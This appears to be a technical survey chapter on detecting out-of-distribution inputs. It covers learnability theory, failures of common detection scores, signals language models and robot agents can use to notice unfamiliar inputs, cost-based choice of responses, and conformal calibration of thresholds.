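Two distributions overlap if some inputs could come from either. In the earlier example, familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and foreign inputs with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. If half of all inputs are foreign, the best rule flags everything above 1 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. If only 1% are foreign, the best rule flags everything above 3.3 and misclassifies about 1%, while a cut-off of 1 would still misclassify 15.9%. Engineers can't estimate the best cut-off from the training data, however many examples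 they collect, because none of those examples are foreign.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Detection is learnable only if the lowest risk on any mix of familiar and foreign inputs equals the weighted average of the lowest risks on each alone. In the example, both of those risks are zero, because a rule that never flags anything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that always flags makes none on foreign ones. The lowest risk on the mix would then have to be zero too, which is impossible because the familiar and foreign inputs overlap.

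AUROC does not depend on the share of foreign inputs, but the difficulty remains. Suppose there is also a foreign source with mean −2. Using an input's value as its score gives an AUROC of 0.92 for the source with mean 2, and reversing the sign gives 0.92 for the source with mean −2. If a detector may receive inputs from both sources equally often, the best score is the distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of only 0.86.

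*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) makes the problem easier by giving the detector the share of unfamiliar inputs in advance. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs then no longer always rules out learning to detect the unfamiliar ones, but few operators would know that share.

### Why separation is not enough

If no input could come from both sources, a perfect rule exists, but the detector still has to learn it. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the rules come from a class of limited complexity, such as neural networks of a fixed size. The same limit on complexity makes learning possible in ordinary classification.

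Garov and Chaudhuri show that allowing more complex rules doesn't help. Suppose one number between 0 and 1 is foreign and all familiar inputs come from the rest. The correct rule accepts everything except the foreign number. Even after a million familiar examples, the detector can't distinguish the foreign number from a familiar one it hasn't seen before. This family of rules is very simple, and they used it to disprove a conjecture by Fang and co-authors that such simplicity would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists.

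They also prove that if a share α of inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all separate domains. With 10% foreign inputs, the bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% from never flagging anything.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues prove that detection in separate domains becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different pictures. Without further assumptions, any picture the detector has not seen might be foreign, so the detector would need to see most of the familiar pictures first.

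A gap between the two sources is more useful. If every foreign input lies further than some known distance τ from every possible familiar input, the detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. This is nearest-neighbour detection with *k* = 1. The accepted region grows to cover the familiar inputs as training examples are added.

Garov and Chaudhuri refine the theory by considering how many examples this takes. Detection is uniformly learnable if engineers can state in advance how many examples are enough for every domain in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the method always reaches the desired accuracy eventually, but the number of examples depends on the familiar distribution. The table gives their main results for inputs with two or more features.

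| What is known about the sources | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Only with a limit on how far the familiar inputs spread |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Only with the same limit |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | No | No |
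| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with the limit |

When the region of familiar inputs is convex, the natural detector flags any input outside the convex hull of the training sample. This test fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc. The hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so the test wrongly flags every other input on the rim.

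Even where the last column has a "yes", the amount of data needed can be impossible to collect. Suppose familiar inputs fill a ball whose radius is five times the gap τ. Covering it with balls of radius τ, each centred on a training example, takes at least 5¹⁰ (about 10 million) examples if inputs have 10 features, and 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) if they have 100. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be why detectors work as well as they do. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

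The gap corresponds to far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, since some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap. The results for smooth densities partly answer this question, but to use them engineers would have to know how smooth the density is. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

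### From an unusual input to another distribution

These theorems concern the worst case in a set of domains, so practical detectors could still do well on the inputs they actually receive. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores fail in common cases too, because they don't directly measure whether an input came from another distribution. A distance score measures whether the input has unusual features, and a score based on the class probabilities or logits measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

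By Bayes' rule, a flag is evidence that an input is unfamiliar only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs trigger it more often than familiar ones do. Engineers can set the rate at which familiar inputs trigger the flag, for example at 5%. The rate for unfamiliar inputs depends on what those inputs are, so engineers can't estimate it from familiar data.

Li and colleagues measured that rate for 14 ImageNet models on three sets of OOD images: iNaturalist, Textures (a collection of surface patterns) and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from classes outside ImageNet-1k. FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for the top softmax probability and over 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy. The softmax score therefore flagged an average of 33.5% of OOD images, nearly seven times the 5% rate for familiar ones. A flag was real evidence that an image was OOD, but the absence of a flag lowered the odds of that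 by only 30%.

Flags can fail to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, which the model had not been trained on, FPR@95 was 95–96%, so these unfamiliar pairs were flagged no more often than familiar ones. The test was harsh in one respect, because the task and labels were the same as in training, and the model may have answered many of the unflagged pairs correctly.

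A small experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates why such failures happen. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The training task had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. Scores based on class probabilities can fail in the same way. A network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

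Density models don't solve the problem either, because they estimate how common an input is among familiar ones, not how much more common it would be elsewhere. In the example with means 0 and 2, an exact density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, detects the foreign source better. Its AUROC is 0.92, because it ranks inputs by their value.

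### Whether better features or more training would help

A failure like the one with dogs could occur because the embeddings lack the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs, or because they contain it among many irrelevant features. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both ImageNet images and OOD images. No real detector can train on the OOD images it will face, so they treated any remaining shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as irreducible.

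They then gave Mahalanobis distance a similar advantage. They used familiar and OOD images together to find the main directions in which the embeddings vary, and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks, so the embeddings did contain much of the information needed. But the choice of directions did not transfer to other OOD datasets. On one network, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but clearly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images.

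Models learn more of the distinguishing features as they get larger, but only slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, and the largest, trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a non-linear detector might find differences that a linear classifier misses, and earlier layers of the network may keep information that the final embedding has lost.

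Li and colleagues tested three other remedies that change the training or the model:

- **Outlier exposure.** A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers detected most sets of new classes better, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell by over 10% on shifted images of familiar classes, such as noisy or blurred ones. The training had taught it to be unsure about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.
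- **Uncertainty due to limited data.** This shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because all plausible versions of the network come to agree. Foreign inputs don't become any rarer in the meantime. In a three-class test, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra class for everything else.** A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

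Because of the drawbacks of outlier exposure, Li and colleagues recommend that engineers first decide whether a model should cope with a change or detect it. A recogniser that copes with fog has learned to ignore it, so its output is a poor signal that fog is present.

### Is far OOD easy to detect?

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that near-OOD inputs are the hardest cases and that many unfamiliar inputs in real use are obvious. The theory supports them, since detection is learnable when the gap between the training data and the OOD data is wide enough. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) also supports them. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models with the same architecture but different training. The type of OOD data, from near OOD to artificial test images, explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and near OOD was the hardest to detect.

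But a detector can miss a difference that is obvious to a person if the difference doesn't show up in the space where the detector measures it. The Textures dataset counts as far OOD for ImageNet, yet Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits did no better than chance on its striped patterns. The match between model and detector explained another 21% of the variation in tests by Krumpl and colleagues, so a detector that works on one model may do badly on another with the same architecture.

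Results outside image classification are even less encouraging. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that had not seen OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. *CURE-OOD* (2026) applied classifier scores to models that predict patients' survival from medical images, and familiar images sometimes scored as more unfamiliar than images acquired in a different way. Large logits count as a sign of confidence in these scores, but in survival models they indicate a high risk of death or another event, and the models tended to predict higher risks for the unfamiliar images.

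### Building a detector for named shifts

If engineers know what kinds of unfamiliar inputs to expect, they can train a detector on examples of them. These examples help the detector estimate how likely an input is among unfamiliar data, which Bayes' rule requires and familiar data can't provide. In *MOOD*, classifiers trained on both familiar and OOD embeddings reached an AUROC of about 1 in several settings where the ordinary detectors performed close to chance. The lung-scan detector described earlier got most of its benefit from only 20 OOD scans.

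This works well when the list of likely intrusions is short, but much less well for a self-driving car, which meets different surprises each time. The example of the hamsters and mice shows that a detector can fail on inputs just outside its list, and the feature choice that failed to transfer shows that preparing for one kind of foreign input can make another harder to detect. Engineers should therefore report such a detector's results separately for the shifts it trained on and for other shifts.

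### Predicting mistakes instead of origin

A more radical reply is that users care whether the answer is wrong, not where the input came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) proposed judging detectors by how well they discard incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to landing aircraft by camera, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. The materials tests in *MOOD* support this view, since the model's average error was no larger on OOD data than on familiar data in 111 of the 264 settings.

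By this standard, some of the best OOD detectors do very badly. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separate right answers on familiar images from wrong ones, and how well they separate each of those groups from OOD images. GRAM compares patterns of activity in many layers of the network. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Right vs wrong answers, familiar images | Rightly classified images vs OOD | Wrongly classified images vs OOD |
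|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM ranked second of the 21 methods at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but it was no better than chance at predicting mistakes on familiar ones. The softmax score does not reliably separate mistakes on familiar images from OOD images, but this hardly matters to a user who wants to reject both. For that user, the softmax score was the best of the three.

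*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for models that recognise actions from video and motion data. On three of four data sets, the softmax score predicted mistakes better than the energy score did, by 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC. On the fourth, the two were nearly equal.

However, predicting that a system will make a mistake doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar. An operator can't tell from a low softmax probability whether the image shows a half-hidden truck or a ferry, and only the ferry calls for a label that the recogniser lacks. Engineers also need inputs with known answers to test an error predictor, and they rarely have those answers for unfamiliar inputs.

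A system can use both kinds of score, each with its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted an answer only if one score indicated that the input was familiar and the softmax score indicated that the label was reliable. They measured performance by F1, which is high when most accepted answers are right and the system accepts most of the familiar inputs that it gets right. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best second score to the softmax score raised F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% on near OOD and from 57.0% to 59.2% on far OOD. They chose the thresholds using the test data, so adding a second score could never lower F1, and gains this small are weak evidence that the second score helps.

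They also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then testing on handwritten digits. The softmax score alone reached 24.4%, an OOD score alone 24.9%, and the two together 26.0%. With thresholds chosen for the digits, the two together would have reached 31.9%. Choosing the thresholds on different OOD data therefore lowered the result by about six points, several times the gain from adding the OOD score to the softmax score.

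## How language models and agents can notice unfamiliar inputs

The aerial recogniser has one task and 10,000 known training images, so its engineers can describe what is familiar to it. A general language model accepts almost any text and attempts almost any task. Most developers don't publish the training data, and they train the model in several phases, such as pre-training on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations. The general text might include a medieval law code even if none of the example conversations discuss one. Whether a question about that code is in-distribution then depends on which phase counts as the training distribution. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity among the obstacles to OOD detection for large language models.

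Checking for text that never occurred in training is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary questions also contain such text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the RedPajama language models. In NQ-Open, a standard set of ordinary questions, 21% of four-token sequences never occur in that text. A ten-token question contains seven four-token sequences, so on average about 1.5 of them are new to the model.

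### Unfamiliar topics, formats and tasks

It helps to ask what is unfamiliar about an input. Its topic may be rare, because even very large datasets contain little about most things. *LMEnt* (2025) counted linked mentions of entities (named people, places, works and so on) in a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Of the roughly 4.3 million entities with at least one linked mention, about three-quarters had ten or fewer, and 13,000 had more than 1,000.

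A familiar topic can also appear in an unfamiliar format. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With one wrong character in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini.

An unfamiliar task is harder to spot, because every word in the request may be common. For example, a user might change one detail of a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. The riddle and the detail are both familiar, but the model has rarely or never seen them together, so it may give the usual answer anyway. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of such errors, in which a frequent pairing in the training data can override the prompt.

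The right remedy depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Looking up a document helps with a rare film and cleaning the text helps with typing errors, but neither helps with the altered riddle.

### Signals and who can use them

The developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds a service on it, and the user might each want a warning about unfamiliar inputs, but they have different access to the system.

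| Signal | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave each token | Developers, and deployers whose supplier returns probabilities |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Several answers to one input | Anyone, at several times the cost |
| Counts in an open training corpus | A searchable corpus | Anyone with access to the search tool |
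| Internal features | The model's weights | Developers, and deployers of models with downloadable weights |
| Distance from past inputs | A store of earlier inputs and a way to embed them | Mainly deployers |
| Stated confidence | One more question to the model | Anyone |

### Token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted a text of N tokens:

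PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes lower perplexity as a sign of more familiar text. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of the four has a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to 9.5. In a text of 100 tokens, the same unlikely token raises it only to 2.1, so averaging can hide a single strange word in a long document.

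Perplexity tracks a model's exposure to text in training to some extent. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared perplexity with phrase counts in the published training data of the OLMo models and found a high correlation. How well perplexity detects unfamiliar inputs, though, depends on the task. Hofmann and colleagues used the perplexity of a model's output to detect inputs from outside its training data. For a model trained to summarise BBC news, the average AUROC over four other sources was 0.64, and for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* it was 0.42, worse than guessing. For a translation model, perplexity did about as well as distances between embeddings. They suggest that the tasks differ because an article has many good summaries, so the next word can be uncertain even when the input is familiar, while a sentence has fewer good translations.

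Choosing the next token is a classification task with tens of thousands of classes, so engineers can also adapt detectors built for classifiers, such as energy scores. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted such detectors to find false statements in a model's reasoning from a single answer, without further training.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

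A model that answers the same question five times with "1978" has probably settled on an answer, while one that gives four different years is probably guessing. Before comparing the answers, the software must group those that mean the same thing, such as "1978" and "in the late seventies, 1978 I believe". As with an ensemble, agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right. If a frequent pairing leads the model to give the usual answer to the altered riddle, all five answers may be wrong in the same way.

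Repeated sampling can be slow, as a test in robotics shows. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a method called STAC, which draws 256 possible action sequences at every step and measures how much they differ from those drawn a step earlier. STAC was the most accurate method in 4 of 16 comparisons. But it took 1.45 seconds per step, while a method without repeated sampling took about 0.04, and in nearly all settings it raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

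### Counts in an open training corpus

Counting avoids relying on the model's own outputs. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used counts from the 4-trillion-token corpus behind the OLMo-2 models to decide when a model should look something up:

1. Extract the entities in the question and count their mentions in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, search Wikipedia before answering.
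2. After each generated sentence, extract its claims as pairs of entities joined by a relation.
3. Count how often the two entities occur within 1,000 tokens of each other.
4. If any pair never does, search for the first entity and the relation, and write the sentence again.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the earlier 2-way combination check to text. In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. The model's own signals showed little uncertainty about the name, but the film and Camerini never occurred together in the corpus.

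On 1,000 questions that require several facts, the smallest OLMo-2 model gave the exact answer 20.1% of the time without searching, 32.7% with this method, and 25.3% with the best competing method. The counts also worked for models with undisclosed training data, presumably because large web corpora overlap. For example, GPT-5-chat's score rose from 50.1% to 59.7%. The method also writes its own search queries, so some of the gain may come from better searches rather than better detection.

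The method's advantage was largest on questions about entities with at most ten mentions, where it beat the model without search by 10 to 17 percentage points. Two methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty triggered searches on these questions but did hardly better than the model without search.

Averaging in step 1 can hide a rare entity. If a question asks about one entity with 10 mentions and another with a million, the average is about 500,000, so the question passes. Exact matching causes false alarms when the corpus uses another name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts mentions of an entity separately from mentions of each of its names. A corpus collected in 2024 has no useful counts for events in 2025.

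A count above zero is weak reassurance, since two names can occur together in a sentence that has nothing to do with the claim. A model can also make mistakes by relying on frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that countries mentioned more often in OLMo-2's training data tend to be larger (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model could do fairly well at comparing countries' sizes by picking the more familiar name, but it would be wrong about large countries that few people write about.

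Counts of plain phrases are a weaker signal than counts of entity pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used the frequency of phrases in the question to predict whether RedPajama's answers were wrong, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Adding counts to token probabilities raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. The larger gain overstates the benefit of the counts, because a simple cut-off on the probabilities alone reached 64.2% on NQ-Open, and the counts helped partly by isolating answers in which the model had printed a bare "Q:" instead of a reply.

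### Internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, chosen from thousands. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used such features to study whether a model's internal activity reflects its ability to recall facts about an entity. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other.

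Some features separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types. One that marked unknown entities was active on the made-up name "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The features also affected behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised the unknown-entity feature in the smallest model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the known-entity feature had the opposite effect, and the model invented a birth date for a made-up player. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

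One explanation for invented answers is that a model declines to answer by default, but features for recognised entities suppress that default. A name that merely looks familiar could then trigger an invented answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this account and reports a search for signs of it among 32,768 features of a small model. The search found a feature that produces the opening word of a refusal, but none that marks invented answers. A monitor using these features could therefore detect an upcoming refusal, which the user will see anyway, but miss the invented answers that need a warning.

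Suresh and colleagues use all the features at once, which also covers unfamiliar formats. If x is the model's internal activity at one token and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, their score is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where s is the median reconstruction error on training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one that is active half the time adds nothing. Unusual text raises the score by activating rare features or by resisting reconstruction. In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, a typing error in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%.

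### Distance from past inputs, and AP-OOD

A deployer can check whether a request resembles those the service normally receives, without knowing what the model was trained on. For example, a company that uses a language model to summarise maintenance reports can store embeddings of past reports and use them to flag a legal contract as unusual, even if the model saw many contracts in training.

A language model produces one embedding per token, and the usual approach is to average them before computing a Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can fail. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text.

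Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it. If the columns of Z are a text's token embeddings, the weighted average is

z̄ = Z softmax(β Zᵀw)

where β controls how strongly the weights favour matching tokens. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens match w with scores of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). Both foreign tokens score 0, so they get equal weights and their average stays at (0, 0). Projected onto w, the familiar text gives 1.93 and the foreign one gives 0.

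AP-OOD computes the same projection for all the training texts joined together, which is also 1.93 here, and squares the difference between that and each text's own projection. The familiar text has a distance of 0 and the foreign one about 3.7. The full method adds up these distances over many learned directions. Training shrinks the distances of familiar texts and penalizes short directions, because w = 0 would give every text a distance of 0. With β = 0 and as many directions as the embedding has numbers, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

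Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on 100,000 inputs to the BBC news summariser without changing the summariser. The table gives FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar texts that AP-OOD fails to flag.

| Foreign texts | Perplexity of the output | Mahalanobis distance of averages | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 77.8% | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 79.4% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
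| Reddit posts | 48.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 47.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The gain is largest for other news articles, the near-OOD case. AP-OOD was also the best method on average for English-to-French translation, but it still failed to flag 75% of out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 80% for the best alternative.

If the deployer has examples of unwanted inputs, AP-OOD can learn to assign them larger distances, and detection improved as Hofmann and colleagues added more examples. They warn that a poor choice of examples can put the boundary in the wrong place. They also say it is unclear how far results on a few data sets show a general ability to detect foreign inputs, because most plausible ones remain untested. Their tests used models built for one task and a small general model with 160 million parameters. A live service is messier than a fixed collection of news because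 its log already contains some odd requests and its normal traffic changes over time.

Fine-tuning the model on the service's own inputs may also help. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on in-distribution data can improve its detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

### Stated confidence

When a model is asked how sure it is, its reply is more generated text, shaped by how people write about confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) had commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer questions and express their confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all. It compared how often the models used each expression with how often it occurs in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books. In a sample of 500 books, 79% of whole-number percentages never occurred, so a statement like "I am 83%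 sure" has few precedents in ordinary prose. The comparison doesn't measure whether the more confident answers were right more often.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether signals from Llama 3.1 8B could separate true statements from false ones when the wording became less familiar. One signal was the probability the model gave when asked whether a statement was true. The study concludes that a model's representations of truth depend on the statement's superficial resemblance to the training data. If so, a model's stated confidence is least useful on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that need a warning.

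### Do models mention unusual inputs unprompted?

None of these studies tests whether a current frontier model flags an unusual input without being asked. The nearest evidence comes from Suresh and colleagues' exam with typing errors. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, saw its score fall from 91.3% to 86.5% when 5% of the words had an error, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. Suresh and colleagues scored only the answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have told a user about them.

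To test directly whether a model notices unfamiliar inputs, researchers could give it a mix of ordinary and unusual ones, ask it only to do the task, and count the replies that mention something odd. Without the ordinary inputs, a model that called everything unusual would get a perfect score.

### Agents that create their own unfamiliar inputs

Each action an agent takes changes its next input. A robot that grips a cable slightly off-centre sees an image that was not in its training runs, so its next movement is less reliable. A software agent that misnames a file may later read the wrong file and base further work on it. Even if the chance of leaving familiar conditions is only 1% per step, the chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps is about 63%.

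Failures are too varied to collect in advance, so Xu and colleagues built a detector, FAIL-Detect, from successful runs only. It computes a score at each step. Their best score uses a normalizing flow trained on camera images and robot positions from successful demonstrations. The flow maps each new observation to a point, and the score is that point's squared distance from zero. The score leaves out the likelihood term for how much the flow stretches space, which is hard to estimate. A second stage sets a threshold for each moment of the task, based on how the score varied over other successful runs.

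FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills, when the best score was used in each setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 50%. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because the operator wouldn't know in advance which score would do best. When the robots started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

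### World models as failure detectors

A world model predicts an agent's next observation from its recent observations and actions. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained one on 83 normal runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. They used the width of the model's predicted range of outcomes as the unfamiliarity score.

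The score classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for Xu and colleagues' flow score and 61.0% for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The test had only 7 normal runs and 9 failures, so the lead over the flow score is less than half a run. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work with a robot that chooses its own actions.

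In one failure, the score rose sharply while the cable still looked secure, before the robot dropped it. The score also rose during harmless attempts to grasp a cable because, as with the tractors, the training data contained relatively few examples.

A robot can't choose what to do from an alarm alone. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two world models for a robot that reads gauges, one on successful readings and one on known failures, such as a gauge half hidden behind a pipe. The system classifies a video as a success if it fits only the success model, a known failure if it fits only the failure model, and an anomaly if it fits neither, perhaps because of glare.

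The best practical score was the error in the predicted embedding, which classified about 91% of each group correctly. When Ho and colleagues raised the threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile of familiar scores, the share of anomalies identified fell from 91% to 77%.

The robot responds differently to each label. After a success, it waits for the next command. After a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it at the end of the round. If an unfamiliar image is blurry because the gauge is far away, the camera zooms in and the robot runs the check again.

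### Choosing a response

An agent that detects an unfamiliar input can proceed, gather more information, ask the user, take a step that it can undo, hand the task to a person, or stop. A reasonable rule is to choose the response with the lowest expected cost. If p is the chance of a serious mistake, L is the loss it would cause, c is the cost of the response and r is the share of the risk it removes, the expected cost is

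c + (1 − r) × p × L

Suppose a software agent is about to change customer records in a format it has rarely seen, and it has a 20% chance of making a mistake. The table uses invented costs in dollars.

| Response | Cost (c) | Risk removed (r) | Total if L = 10 | Total if L = 1,000 | Total if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0% | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Read the documentation | 2 | 50% | 3 | 102 | 1,002 |
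| Ask the user | 5 | 60% | 5.8 | 85 | 805 |
| Change a copy first | 10 | 80% | 10.4 | 50 | 410 |
| Hand over to an expert | 60 | 95% | 60.1 | 70 | 160 |
| Stop | 150 | 100% | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The agent should proceed when little is at stake, work on a copy when a mistake would cost $1,000, and stop when it would cost $10,000. It can also combine responses, for example by reading the documentation and then recalculating with a lower p. Min and colleagues similarly argue for searching when in doubt, because an unnecessary search causes a short delay, while a missed falsehood gives the user a wrong answer.

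The hardest number to obtain is p. Engineers can't get it from an unfamiliarity score, so they have to record how often flagged cases end badly. The share of risk removed also depends on what is unfamiliar. Documentation helps with a strange file format, but only the user can explain an ambiguous request.

More information can even make answers less accurate. When the smallest OLMo-2 model searched after every sentence, its share of exact answers on a second set of questions fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Stopping partway through a task can also cause harm, such as when an agent has deleted the old records but not yet written the new ones. The agent should therefore check for unfamiliar inputs before any step it cannot undo.

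## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Engineers cannot set the threshold from a raw unfamiliarity score alone, because a squared Mahalanobis distance of 80, for example, may be extreme for one network and ordinary for another. Conformal methods solve this by ranking each new score among the scores of familiar inputs, which puts every detector on the same scale.

### From a score to a flag

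Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside *n* familiar inputs as a calibration set, and build the detector from the remaining training data.
2. Freeze the detector and score every calibration input.
3. Score the new input in the same way, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
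5. Flag the input if p is at most α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

With 999 calibration inputs, a new input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/1,000, the smallest possible. If 29 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03, so the system flags it at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

The procedure flags a familiar input with probability at most α, however crude the score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only the top 50 places give a p-value of 0.05 or less.

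The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new familiar input and the calibration inputs could swap places without changing the probabilities. Video easily breaks this assumption. If the aerial recogniser's engineers put alternate frames of each flight into the training and calibration sets, every calibration frame will closely resemble a training frame. The calibration scores will then be too low, and new flights will trigger too many false alarms. The engineers should hold out whole flights for calibration instead.

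The guarantee does not ensure that the detector will flag unfamiliar inputs. A detector that gives every input a random score has valid p-values, but at α = 5% it flags only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

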